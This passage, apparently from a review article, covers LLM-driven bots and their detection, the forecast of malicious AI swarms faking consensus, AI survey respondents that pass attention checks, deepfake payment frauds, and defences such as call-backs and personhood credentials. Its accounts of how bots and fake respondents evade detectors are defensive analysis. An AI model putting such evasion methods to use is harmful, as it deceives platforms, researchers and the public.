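
| Evidence used | Accuracy on fox8 data | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

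With the profile alone, TRACE-Bot did as well on fox8 as it did with all its inputs, and better on BotSim-24. This is surprising for a system designed to recognise the traces of LLMs. A likely explanation is the way Yang and Menczer assembled the fox8 data. The bots came from one botnet in 2023, and their profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrencies. The human accounts came from four research collections that were years older. A detector could therefore score well by telling cryptocurrency enthusiasts from everyone else, or recent profiles from old ones, without learning anything about LLMs. TRACE-Bot was also trained on some fox8 bots and tested on others from the same operator.

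### Unfamiliar and simulated bots

In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on GraphMind, a botnet they simulated with contacts that resemble a human social network. A text detector was right about 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Five network detectors, which examine accounts' contacts, were right 60% to 77% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% on TwiBot-22, the real Twitter data the researchers had trained them on.

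Detectors differed widely within these ranges. One network detector lost about 20 percentage points and another lost almost nothing, so GraphMind did not defeat network-based detection as a whole. Some detectors did better on BotSim-24 than on the real accounts, because the simulated bots had few contacts. The detectability of a simulated botnet depends on what its designers chose to imitate, and a detector's score on it may not carry over to bots run for profit.

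| Detector | Result on data like its training data | Result on other data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier, with a cut-off chosen on fox8 | F1 of 0.84 | Flagged 41% of random accounts, apparently mostly in error |
| Best three text detectors of Trokhymovych and colleagues | AUROC of 0.96–0.97 | AUROC of 0.71–0.72 on fox8 posts |
| Katyal's account-history detector | AUROC of 0.98 | No labelled test |
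| TRACE-Bot | 97.5%–98.5% accuracy | No test |
| Five network detectors | 74%–82% accuracy | 60%–77% on GraphMind, 73%–90% on BotSim-24 |

A platform always faces the situation in the right-hand column, because next month's bots come from operators who are not in its training data. The two detectors with the most impressive scores have no measured result in that column. Katyal ran the account-history detector on 100 accounts from another collection, and the ones it rated most bot-like had empty profiles and names ending in long numbers. But the accounts were not labelled, so this does not show how accurate the detector is. A convincing test would train the detector on botnets from some operators and test it on botnets from others, alongside ordinary accounts from the same months.

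### Whether bots could fake a consensus

In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors, including Menczer, published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in *Science*. The paper is about what many accounts could do together, rather than whether someone can recognise a single account. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

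They worry most about faked consensus. People form opinions partly by noticing what others think, which is sensible as long as the others made up their minds separately. Suppose independent commenters are right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question. Each "yes" should multiply a reader's odds in favour of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and ten should multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If a single operator wrote all ten, they should count for no more than one comment, and for less if the operator is lying, so a reader who takes them for ten people will be far too confident.

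Older botnets also tried this, but they repeated the same messages. LLM-driven accounts could each word the point differently, using the slang of whichever community they had joined. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians, and to flood the web with text that later models will learn from. Some operators might benefit even if their bots are exposed, since people who know that bots are present may start to distrust real users.

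The article presents these harms as conditional, and nobody has documented a swarm that meets the full definition. Even fox8 falls well short, because although its accounts kept up personas and replied to one another, Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program with fixed probabilities decided when each one posted, replied or reposted. Researchers have separately measured some of the capabilities a swarm would need, such as the persuasiveness of LLMs in conversation, but the claim that these capabilities will work together at scale and without much supervision is a forecast.

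Sceptics can point to evidence the article cites. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If the difficulty was getting people to read the posts, making them cheaper to write won't help. The AI-run accounts that researchers have found don't seem to have attracted many readers either. The largest group in the study of GAN faces, 1,066 accounts that reposted the same sources, averaged ten followers each.

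Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign depended on human staff, which limited its speed and how many variations it could try. They add that it also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of votes would not capture. Their reply is more convincing for small communities than for national elections. In a discussion with 12 comments on one side and 8 on the other, five bots are enough to reverse the apparent majority. Changing the apparent opinion of a country would take a great many accounts, and large coordinated groups are easier to detect. (The low follower counts may also mislead, since an operation that attracts a real audience may be better at avoiding researchers.)

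The article's first remedy is for platforms to scan constantly for accounts whose actions coincide too often to be independent, with outside auditors checking the results. Platforms would then not have to judge whether a post is true. Users could also switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from probable swarms. Both proposals depend on detectors like those above, and a shield with many false alarms would label or hide real people's posts. Schroeder and colleagues want to test detectors against simulated swarms, but the tests would be only as realistic as the simulations.

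Other proposals depend less on judging each account correctly. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, discount suspicious likes when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bots. Regulators could threaten non-compliant platforms with exclusion from advertising markets or app stores. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities and other independent bodies, would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. The article also recommends giving researchers better access to platform data. Together, the observatory and this access could replace some of the measurements that ended in 2023.

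The article also discusses using AI agents to answer a swarm with openly labelled corrections. It calls this perhaps the most dangerous option, because a government could use the same agents against its critics. None of these measures is presented as a way to stop every swarm, but they are meant to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be caught.

### Respondents who are not people

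Fake respondents in an online survey do not have to persuade anyone, because the researcher counts every answer that looks valid. To filter out bad answers, researchers include attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading them can get right, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. These checks work against people who click at random and against simple scripts, but an LLM can pass them because it follows written instructions well.

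In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025), Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It stuck to an assigned age, income and background, kept track of its earlier answers, and matched its writing to the persona's level of education. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

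A few such respondents could change the result of a close poll. If 1,500 people answer and one candidate leads by one percentage point, the lead is 15 people, and 16 fake answers for the other candidate reverse it. On a social network, a fake account has no influence until its operator finds an audience. Researchers also have less to examine in a survey than on a social network, since a respondent may leave only one questionnaire and has no public contacts. The typing and mouse movements that reveal web agents could help identify fake respondents, if the survey software records them.

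Westwood's experiment measured what an AI respondent can do, not how many respondents in real surveys are AI. That share is hard to estimate because trap questions tend to catch only the careless bots. Suppose 2% of human respondents fail a trap question, and 3% of all respondents fail it. If half of the AI respondents fail, they make up about 2% of the sample. If only one in ten fails because most operators have prepared for the question, the same 3% overall failure rate means that AI respondents make up about 12.5% of the sample.

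## Case reports of fraud and influence operations

A large fraud usually comes to light even if nobody recognises the fake, because somebody has to explain the missing money. Police notices, indictments and news reports can therefore describe imitations that fooled everyone at the time. But they mostly cover successful frauds whose victims were willing to report the loss, so they can't show how often such attempts fail.

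### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the British engineering firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee then joined a video conference with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and over a week made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports. Arup lost HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

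Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but set this aside. An email from a finance chief is easy to doubt, but the deepfakes added several familiar colleagues who all seemed to know about the deal.

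The imitation may have been fairly crude. Baron Chan, a senior police officer, told the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and added fake voices. If so, the fake colleagues could not have answered an unexpected question.

The fraud came to light only when someone contacted headquarters, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The same contact a week earlier would have prevented it. In this check, which security staff call a call-back, the employee ends the conversation, looks up the supposed sender's number in the company directory and calls to ask whether the request is real. The number must not come from the message or the caller. A call-back can stop even a fraudster who copies the finance chief's face and voice perfectly, because the employee reaches the real finance chief.

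A call-back takes a few minutes, and some people do something similar unprompted, including the participants who put off Figueiredo and colleagues' automated caller. A call-back can fail if the fraudster has taken over the real person's phone number, or if the employee believes the deal is too secret to mention on the phone.

### A cloned voice at an Italian bank

Fraudsters stole €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, in a scheme that began in February 2026. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the instruction. The chairman told the finance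 department to arrange transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

Fideuram itself detected irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover about €53 million. The sources put the missing amount at about €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

The whole account comes from two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, but the report does not explain how anyone established this. The chairman may not have known the lawyer's voice well, so a human impostor might have deceived him too. The case is good evidence of the loss and of the false message, but weaker evidence that the fraud needed a cloned voice.

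Reuters also mentions a 2025 case in which the fraud relied more clearly on an imitated voice. Fraudsters posed as an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered. A call to the ministry's switchboard would have stopped the transfer.

Fideuram's finance department could easily have called back the chairman to check the order, and he would have confirmed it because he had really given it. Only a call to Intesa's chief executive, who had supposedly made the original request, would have exposed the fraud.

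### A second person who was not on the call

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies around the world. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the method, which the group allegedly tried on thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An accounting employee received an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. On a phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The "executive" referred the employee to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and gave the payment instructions.

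People did much of this work. One defendant allegedly played British lawyers with the help of a handwritten script. Brinsa, a consultant on AI risk, reports in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026) that the group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who searched for the name would have found a real person. If an employee asked whether a colleague had signed the confidentiality agreement, the scripted answer was "not yet", which discouraged the employee from consulting anybody.

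In October 2024, the group allegedly deceived an employee of a New York investment firm into authorising a transfer of $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. A month later, according to Brinsa, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme. The indictment does not include the reason the New York department stepped in, so the case shows that a second check can work, but not how often it would.

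Under a second-approver rule, a payment above some limit goes out only after another employee, who has not spoken to the callers, confirms the reason for it and the receiving account. How much this helps depends on whether the second employee judges the payment independently. Suppose a fraudster can fool one employee in three. The fraudster would get past both about one time in nine if the second approver makes a fresh check, but still one time in three if the second approver signs whatever a trusted colleague has signed.

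The main drawbacks of a second check are the staff time it takes and the delay to payments. If a company makes 200 large payments a year and a second check on each one takes ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, the checks cost $2,000 a year. They would pay for themselves even if they prevented only one loss like Rhode Island's in more than 1,300 years. Small firms may find second checks harder because they often have only one person who handles payments.

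The charges are unproven, and extradition requests for all three men are pending. Prosecutors also have a reason to present their case as something new. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) says the defendants used "super intelligence", while the indictment, as Brinsa points out, refers only to artificial intelligence. The alleged method needed no more than voice cloning and face-swapping software.

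### Questions a caller can't answer

An employee who suspects that a caller is impersonating the boss can ask a test question instead of hanging up. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the carmaker's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

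A question that only the real person could answer works however good the fake voice is, as long as the answer is not online or in an email account that the fraudster can read. A password agreed within a family or a finance team works the same way. It costs nothing, but people have to remember it and be willing to ask for it.

Other challenges are designed to make a fake visible. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2024) asked people on video to perform tasks that face-swapping software handles poorly, such as covering part of the face. Human judges distinguished real from fake videos with an AUROC of 0.886, and an automated score reached 0.801. People who watch ordinary clips do much worse, at close to chance. But the judges would still rate the fake as more genuine in about one in nine pairs of real and fake videos. Newer software may also cope better with a hand in front of the face, though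 it can't work out a book's title from a voice recording.

### Passwords and false websites

The employees in the frauds above were authorised to make the payments, so the criminals did not need to log in to anything. Many phishing emails are instead designed to steal passwords.

A passkey replaces the password with two linked cryptographic keys, one stored by the website and the other kept secret on the user's phone or computer. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number and the device signs it with the secret key. The browser first checks the site's address, and the device uses the passkey only for the address where the user created it. A copy of a bank's page at another address therefore gets no signature, even if it fools the customer.

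Google tested the principle on its own users before passkeys were common. *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) reports that a code sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Security keys, small devices that check the website's address, stopped every attack of both kinds. People who buy security keys are probably more careful than most, but the result also follows from the design, because the user has no code to type into the wrong page.

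Extra log-in checks can shut out account owners. In the same work, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Websites therefore need a way to let locked-out users back in, and fraudsters can attack that instead. If a bank's helpline resets an account for anyone who sounds like the customer and knows their date of birth, a passkey gives the account very little protection.

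Fang and colleagues built a voice agent that logged in to a bank with a password and a code that the victim read out. Passkeys would have helped against this agent, because a customer can't read one out. They would not have helped Arup, because the real employee logged in.

### Employees under other people's names

North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed American identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. In the case it describes, the workers used 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 US businesses and two foreign ones.

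In a second case, a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme generated more than $5 million for North Korea. The scheme involved more than 100 American employers and at least 80 stolen identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The two Americans who helped the scheme received sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ's Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026).

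Accomplices in the US ran "laptop farms". The employer posts a company laptop to the new recruit's supposed US home, where an accomplice plugs it in. The real worker operates it from abroad, but the employer sees an American address and internet connection. Website defences that trust home connections have the same weakness.

The workers do real work, so their wages are not a pure loss, but the employer also has to find out what they did with its data. According to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*, two other laptop farm hosts, each sentenced to 18 months in prison, had placed workers who earned a combined $1.2 million and whose employers spent over $1.5 million on cleaning up.

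The court notices mostly describe stolen identities and a spare room full of laptops, which are enough to run these schemes without AI. The evidence that AI is used comes largely from companies. In 2024, KnowBe4, which trains staff to recognise phishing, published an account of how it had mistakenly hired an impostor. It had interviewed the applicant by video four times and run a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The photograph on file was a stock picture altered with AI. The company discovered the deception when the new recruit's laptop started loading malware.

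Anthropic's threat report of August 2025, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a larger role for AI. The company found North Korean workers who could not write basic code or professional English without help, but used its model Claude to pass technical interviews and keep their jobs. Anthropic could see the workers' requests, which are better evidence than an interviewer's suspicion. But it could not see how they would have managed without Claude, and it has some interest in describing Claude as capable because it sells Claude as a coding assistant. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 the security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in interviews and ran a laptop farm in the US.

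A background check confirms that an identity exists and has no criminal record, but not that it belongs to the applicant. An in-person check can confirm that it does. The recruit visits an office or a trusted agent, shows a passport, and collects the laptop there. A fraudster working from abroad can't attend, and a stand-in would have to resemble both the passport photo and the face on the video calls. Fraudsters have American accomplices who host laptops at home, but taking a false document into the employer's office would be riskier for them.

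The check might cost $600 for a flight and a hotel room, far less than the roughly $50,000 per employer that the fraud brought in in the second case. But an employer has to pay for the check for every remote recruit, nearly all of whom are genuine, and some disabled applicants may find the journey difficult. The schemes have continued. In October 2026 the Justice Department took action against others that had affected more than 70 American companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026).

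### Networks of invented people

Influence operations don't leave a financial loss that would expose them, so investigators have to search for them. AI companies have unusual evidence because they can read what an operator asks a model to do.

*Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and decided whether the persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The operator set the personas to respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. The network is closer than fox8 to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear, since fox8's accounts probably chose their actions by fixed probabilities.

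The service promoted political views for clients in several countries. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled those of state-affiliated groups, but could not confirm that a state was behind them. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The number of accounts measures the bots' activity and doesn't show how many people answered them or changed their minds. The lack of viral posts may not have bothered the operator, who seems to have preferred long-running contact to sudden attention.

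OpenAI found that operations with clearer links to states had little reach. Its 2024 report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* covers five campaigns, including two from Russia, one from China and one from Iran. The campaigns used OpenAI's models to write and translate posts, and some generated replies to their own posts to look popular. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact or attracted much genuine engagement.

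These results are evidence that fluent text alone isn't enough to win an audience, but weaker evidence that AI personas don't work at all. Both reports predate the models of 2026 and cover operators whom the provider caught. An operator who runs an open model on rented computers sends no text through OpenAI or Anthropic for them to check. The companies also have an interest in showing that they are watchful and that the harm so far has been small.

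The procedures that stop fraud offer little protection against influence operations, because readers don't pay a persona or give it access to anything. These procedures do help people who are about to rely on a persona. A journalist can ask to meet an account's owner before quoting it, and a politician's office can phone a constituent before counting a letter. But nobody will do this for every comment in a busy discussion, where a persona only has to be seen to serve its purpose.

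### What the official totals count

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to give separate figures for AI. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The breakdown below combines the FBI's totals with the AI-related amounts in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

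| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses in complaints that refer to AI | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | Over $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Romance | Over $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Calls from a "relative" in distress | Over $5 million | – | – |

Business email compromise is the FBI's term for fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment, so it should include most cases like Arup's. The AI-related total for the year is only slightly more than Arup lost in one week. Either such frauds were still rare among people who complain to the FBI, or many complaints did not mention AI, as may be true of romance fraud. The FBI says its figures may be too low.

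The investment figure could also overstate imitation. Fraudsters often promise profits from an AI trading program, and a complaint about such a promise mentions AI even if a person wrote every message. It could then be counted together with complaints about cloned voices.

In November 2026 the FBI said that a group linked to North Korea had stolen over $400 million in cryptocurrency through fake video calls, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). That is far more than the smaller entries in the table. The amount is easier to check than most because anyone can follow cryptocurrency payments on a public ledger, but the ledger doesn't show whether a deepfake persuaded the victims to hand over the money.

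Surveys of companies give much more alarming numbers. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes one in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said that their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, and a quarter of the victims had lost over $1 million. A count of suspected incidents would include a bad connection that made a genuine colleague look odd and miss any deepfake that nobody suspected. Companies that have had an incident may also be more willing to answer a survey about deepfakes. If a quarter of incidents at ordinary companies really cost over $1 million each, 31 American victims losing that much would have been enough to exceed the FBI's entire AI-related total for business email compromise.

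## Designs that prove a user is a person or label a machine

A call-back works because the employee knows whom to ring. A forum or a ticket shop has nobody to ring. It needs to know whether a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people, but seldom who those people are. Software can now imitate human writing, solve many puzzles and, with some effort, copy mouse movements, so some designers have stopped trying to tell people from machines by their behaviour. They want people to present proof that they are human, or machines to carry a label.

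### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. In *Personhood credentials*, Steven Adler of OpenAI and 31 co-authors set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to trace how the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

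The design relies on in-person enrolment, because AI can't turn up in person, and on well-made cryptography for everything after that, because AI can't break it.

A person enrols with an issuer, which might be a government, a company or a non-profit. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and hasn't enrolled before. It can read the signed data on a passport's chip, scan a body part such as the iris and compare it with earlier scans, or ask existing members to vouch for the applicant. Vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they haven't already enrolled, because a person with two separate circles of friends could get two credentials.

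The applicant's phone then creates a linked pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that somebody has used a passport number to enrol without recording which public key went with it.

When the person later opens an account, the website asks for proof of a credential. The phone proves that it holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.

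### Proving it without showing it

Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. Every result is the remainder after division by 23. If the private key is 7, the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. Real keys are so large that nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one.

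To prove that it holds the key, the phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16. The website replies with another random number, say 3. The phone answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which it reduces to 3 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The website checks that 2³ matches 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so it accepts the proof.

Someone without the key could pass only by guessing the website's number in advance. If they knew it would be 3, they could choose the answer first and work backwards to the 16. A guess succeeds one time in 11 in the toy version and almost never with real keys. A record of the three numbers reveals nothing about the key, because anybody could have made up the same numbers afterwards by working backwards.

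So far, the exchange reveals which public key the website is checking. To hide that, the phone runs the exchange for two keys at once, its own and a stranger's. The website sends a single number, which the phone can split into any two parts that add up to it. The phone chooses the stranger's part in advance, which lets it forge that half of the exchange. The website's number then determines the other part, which the phone can answer only with its own private key. Both halves pass the check, and the website can't tell which one was forged. The method extends to a list of a million keys, though practical systems use more compact proofs.

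Another number, called a nullifier, limits each person to one account per website. The phone computes it from its private key and the website's name, using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and sends it with a proof that the calculation was done correctly. The same key always gives the same nullifier on the same website, so the website can detect a second sign-up or a banned user who comes back. The key gives a different nullifier on every other website, so two sites can't link a person's accounts by comparing nullifiers.

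If someone loses their phone, an issuer that doesn't know which key belongs to whom can't cancel the lost one, and if it issues another, the person has two. *Personhood credentials* suggests short expiry dates, so that a lost or stolen credential soon stops working. But if every renewal creates a new key, the nullifiers change too, and websites' bans based on the old ones stop working.

### The price of a thousand accounts

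One operator can open a thousand accounts alone unless the website requires credentials, in which case the operator also needs other people's. How many depends on whether the website accepts several issuers and whether it allows more than one account per credential.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents post paid jobs for human workers. The jobs include credential fraud and getting past log-in checks, at a median of $25. The table uses $25 as a rough, assumed price for borrowing a credential.

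| Website's rule | Credentials needed for 1,000 accounts | People needed | Cost at $25 per credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer, one account per credential | 1,000 | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| Three issuers, one account per credential | 1,000 | 334 | $25,000 |
| Three issuers, three accounts per credential | 334 | 112 | $8,350 |

For a spammer whose accounts each reach 500 targets before a ban, $25 per account adds 5 cents per target. In the earlier example, where one target in 1,000 pays and a model-written message costs 2 cents, that raises the break-even value of a victim from $20 to $70. This is an obstacle to low-value fraud but not to someone seeking $5,000 from each victim. The operator would also eventually run short of people to supply credentials, because a banned credential can't be used on that site again until it changes.

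The credential doesn't show who is typing. A person can enrol honestly, open one account and hand it to a bot. *Personhood credentials* acknowledges this but argues that a catfisher with one profile will do less harm than one with many. The argument holds for faked crowds, which depend on having many accounts. It is weaker for romance fraud, because software can use one dating profile to hold 30 conversations at once. A dating site would have to limit conversations per credential as well as accounts. A credential would not have helped Arup, where the employee needed to know that the caller was the finance chief, not just a person.

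Control of accounts can become concentrated when credentials are worth money, as happened in Idena, a proof-of-personhood system linked to a cryptocurrency. Idena made its members take tests at the same moment, much as Douceur's theorem requires. Porcelli reports that the system broke up into hidden pools, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid members for the use of their keys. By May 2022, just 23 entities controlled about two fifths of the accounts, or more, even though the members were real people and the tests may have worked as intended.

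### What people can actually use

The largest system in use is World ID, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded as Worldcoin. A device called the Orb scans the applicant's iris, and the user's phone then produces zero-knowledge proofs with a separate nullifier for each purpose. World says it has verified about 18 million people, or about one in 450 worldwide, up from 6 million in July 2024.

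The World Foundation raised $52 million from a sale of its cryptocurrency to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). A version for banks launched in October (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but the "proof of human" still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

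With so few holders, a website can hardly require the credential, and an optional badge reveals little about accounts without one. On a hypothetical platform with 950 people and 50 bots, where no bot has a badge, the chance that an account without a badge is a bot rises only from 5% to 5.05% if 1% of the people have one. If 90% of the people have one, it rises to 34%. A badge can still reassure a Tinder user about a particular match, but it does little to help Tinder find bots when few people have one.

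Governments could reach far more people. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallets don't yet meet both requirements for a personhood credential, although the identity data they hold, which the state issues once per person, seems an ideal basis for one. Porcelli points out that websites can recognise a user's identity data across visits if the wallet presents it in the ordinary way. The EU's reference app has zero-knowledge proofs switched off. The wallet can also create a separate pseudonym for each website, but users can delete one and get another, so pseudonyms don't limit anybody to one account. Sites must also register before they can query the wallet directly.

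Porcelli proposes a way round some of this. One registered issuer checks the user's wallet and signs a batch of tokens without seeing them. This is a blind signature, often compared to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature comes through onto a slip the signer never sees. The user's browser then uses one token per website session. The token shows the site only that a trusted issuer signed it, and the issuer can't recognise it later. For now, someone who creates ten pseudonyms can collect ten batches, and Porcelli acknowledges that a firm limit per person has to wait for better wallets.

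British Columbia already issues a credential of this general kind. Most platforms' own checks are more modest. X requires a unique phone number from contributors to Community Notes, its fact-checking feature, and Elon Musk cited bots as one reason for charging subscribers. Other sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence. Fraudsters can rent virtual phone numbers and buy photographs of strangers holding up their passports. In its annual report for 2023, Meta estimated that about 10% of its monthly active users were duplicate accounts and about 4% were false ones, so whatever checks it ran let many such accounts through.

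### Objections to personhood credentials

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on documents would shut them out. Refugees might find a credential especially hard to get or keep, and anyone without a suitable phone would struggle. *Personhood credentials* argues that issuers can use other methods, such as biometrics, and that websites can require the credential only for extra features. It adds that existing barriers, such as credit-card checks, exclude people too.

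The reply is sound while credentials are rare, but it weakens as they spread. In the Tinder calculation, once nine people in ten have a badge, an account without one has a one-in-three chance of being a bot, and a website's operators will be tempted to treat users without badges as suspect. An "optional" credential then becomes compulsory in practice, even though nobody decided to require it.

A second worry is surveillance. People who had to show a passport to get an account may hold back from criticising their government, even if cryptographers assure them of their privacy. The issuer knows who enrolled, but the credential doesn't reveal to the issuer where they use it. Websites can still track visitors by internet address and browser traits, as they do now, and a state that issues the credential can take it away from a dissident.

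Sites may also prefer cruder methods. Porcelli cites a study of American states that require age checks, where a single provider serves over 60% of the websites that verify their visitors. The provider often requires a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site the person wants to visit. Proponents of personhood credentials think such systems are likely if nobody builds a private one. The study supports their concern, but it also suggests that websites under legal pressure may not wait for a private system.

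An issuer can also abuse its power by refusing to enrol people, favouring certain websites or secretly creating credentials for its own use. *Personhood credentials* proposes outside audits, published software and, most importantly, several competing issuers, so that nobody depends on one. But if a website accepts five issuers, a person can hold five credentials, and a single corrupt issuer can let in any number of bots until the website stops trusting it. The paper considers a handful of credentials per person a fair compromise between privacy and control, which seems right for a forum but not for an election.

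The market for credentials is the hardest problem, because the seller is a real person who passed the check. The proposed remedies are expiry dates, repeated checks that the original holder still has the credential, and limits on how much each credential can do. Porcelli describes another deterrent from the research literature, in which anyone who buys the use of a token could also steal the seller's secret key. People might hesitate to risk the key to their digital life for $25. But no standard includes this yet, and someone poor enough may rent out a credential anyway.

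(Conflicts of interest deserve a mention here. OpenAI sells the sort of model that makes the problem worse, its chief executive co-founded World, and several of the 32 authors worked for OpenAI. A researcher from World's developer also contributed ideas. The paper disclaims any endorsement of World ID, and it sets out the objections at length, so this is a reason to read it carefully rather than to dismiss it.)

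Cloudflare warns that today's anonymous credentials need replacements that can withstand quantum computers, and that these should come before mass adoption. It thinks the field is close to a practical solution.

### A genuine device

Most people already carry a phone, a scarce item that a website could check. In device attestation, the manufacturer uses secrets and code built into the hardware to vouch for a device and the software running on it. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. The device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens and uses one when a website would otherwise show a CAPTCHA. The website can't link one token to another, so the tokens don't reveal which device sent them.

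A token proves that an approved device made the request, but not that a person was using the device. The phone sends the token in the background, and the token looks the same whether a person or a program tapped the screen. The hosts of the North Korean laptop farms also had genuine machines in American homes.

Tokens make bots more expensive. If a $200 phone receives ten tokens a day for a year, each token costs about 5.5 cents, while hired workers solve a CAPTCHA for at most 2.5 cents. The cost of phones therefore matters to a spammer but very little to a fraudster who needs only a few accounts.

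Browser makers have objected to attestation on other grounds. Mozilla's *PACT*, an article from June 2026, argues that it gives device makers control over who may use the web, because a site that trusts only approved hardware shuts out everything else. In 2023, Google abandoned its proposal for Web Environment Integrity, which would have verified the browser as well as the device. Mozilla argues that a new browser would have had almost no chance if websites had kept lists of approved ones.

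Cloudflare announced an alternative that month with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Any website can endorse a user based on evidence such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an old account in good standing. The browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden counter. Websites can raise the counter for good behaviour and lower it for bad, without seeing its value or recognising the visitor. Visitors without an endorsement would get a CAPTCHA or a log-in page, as they do now.

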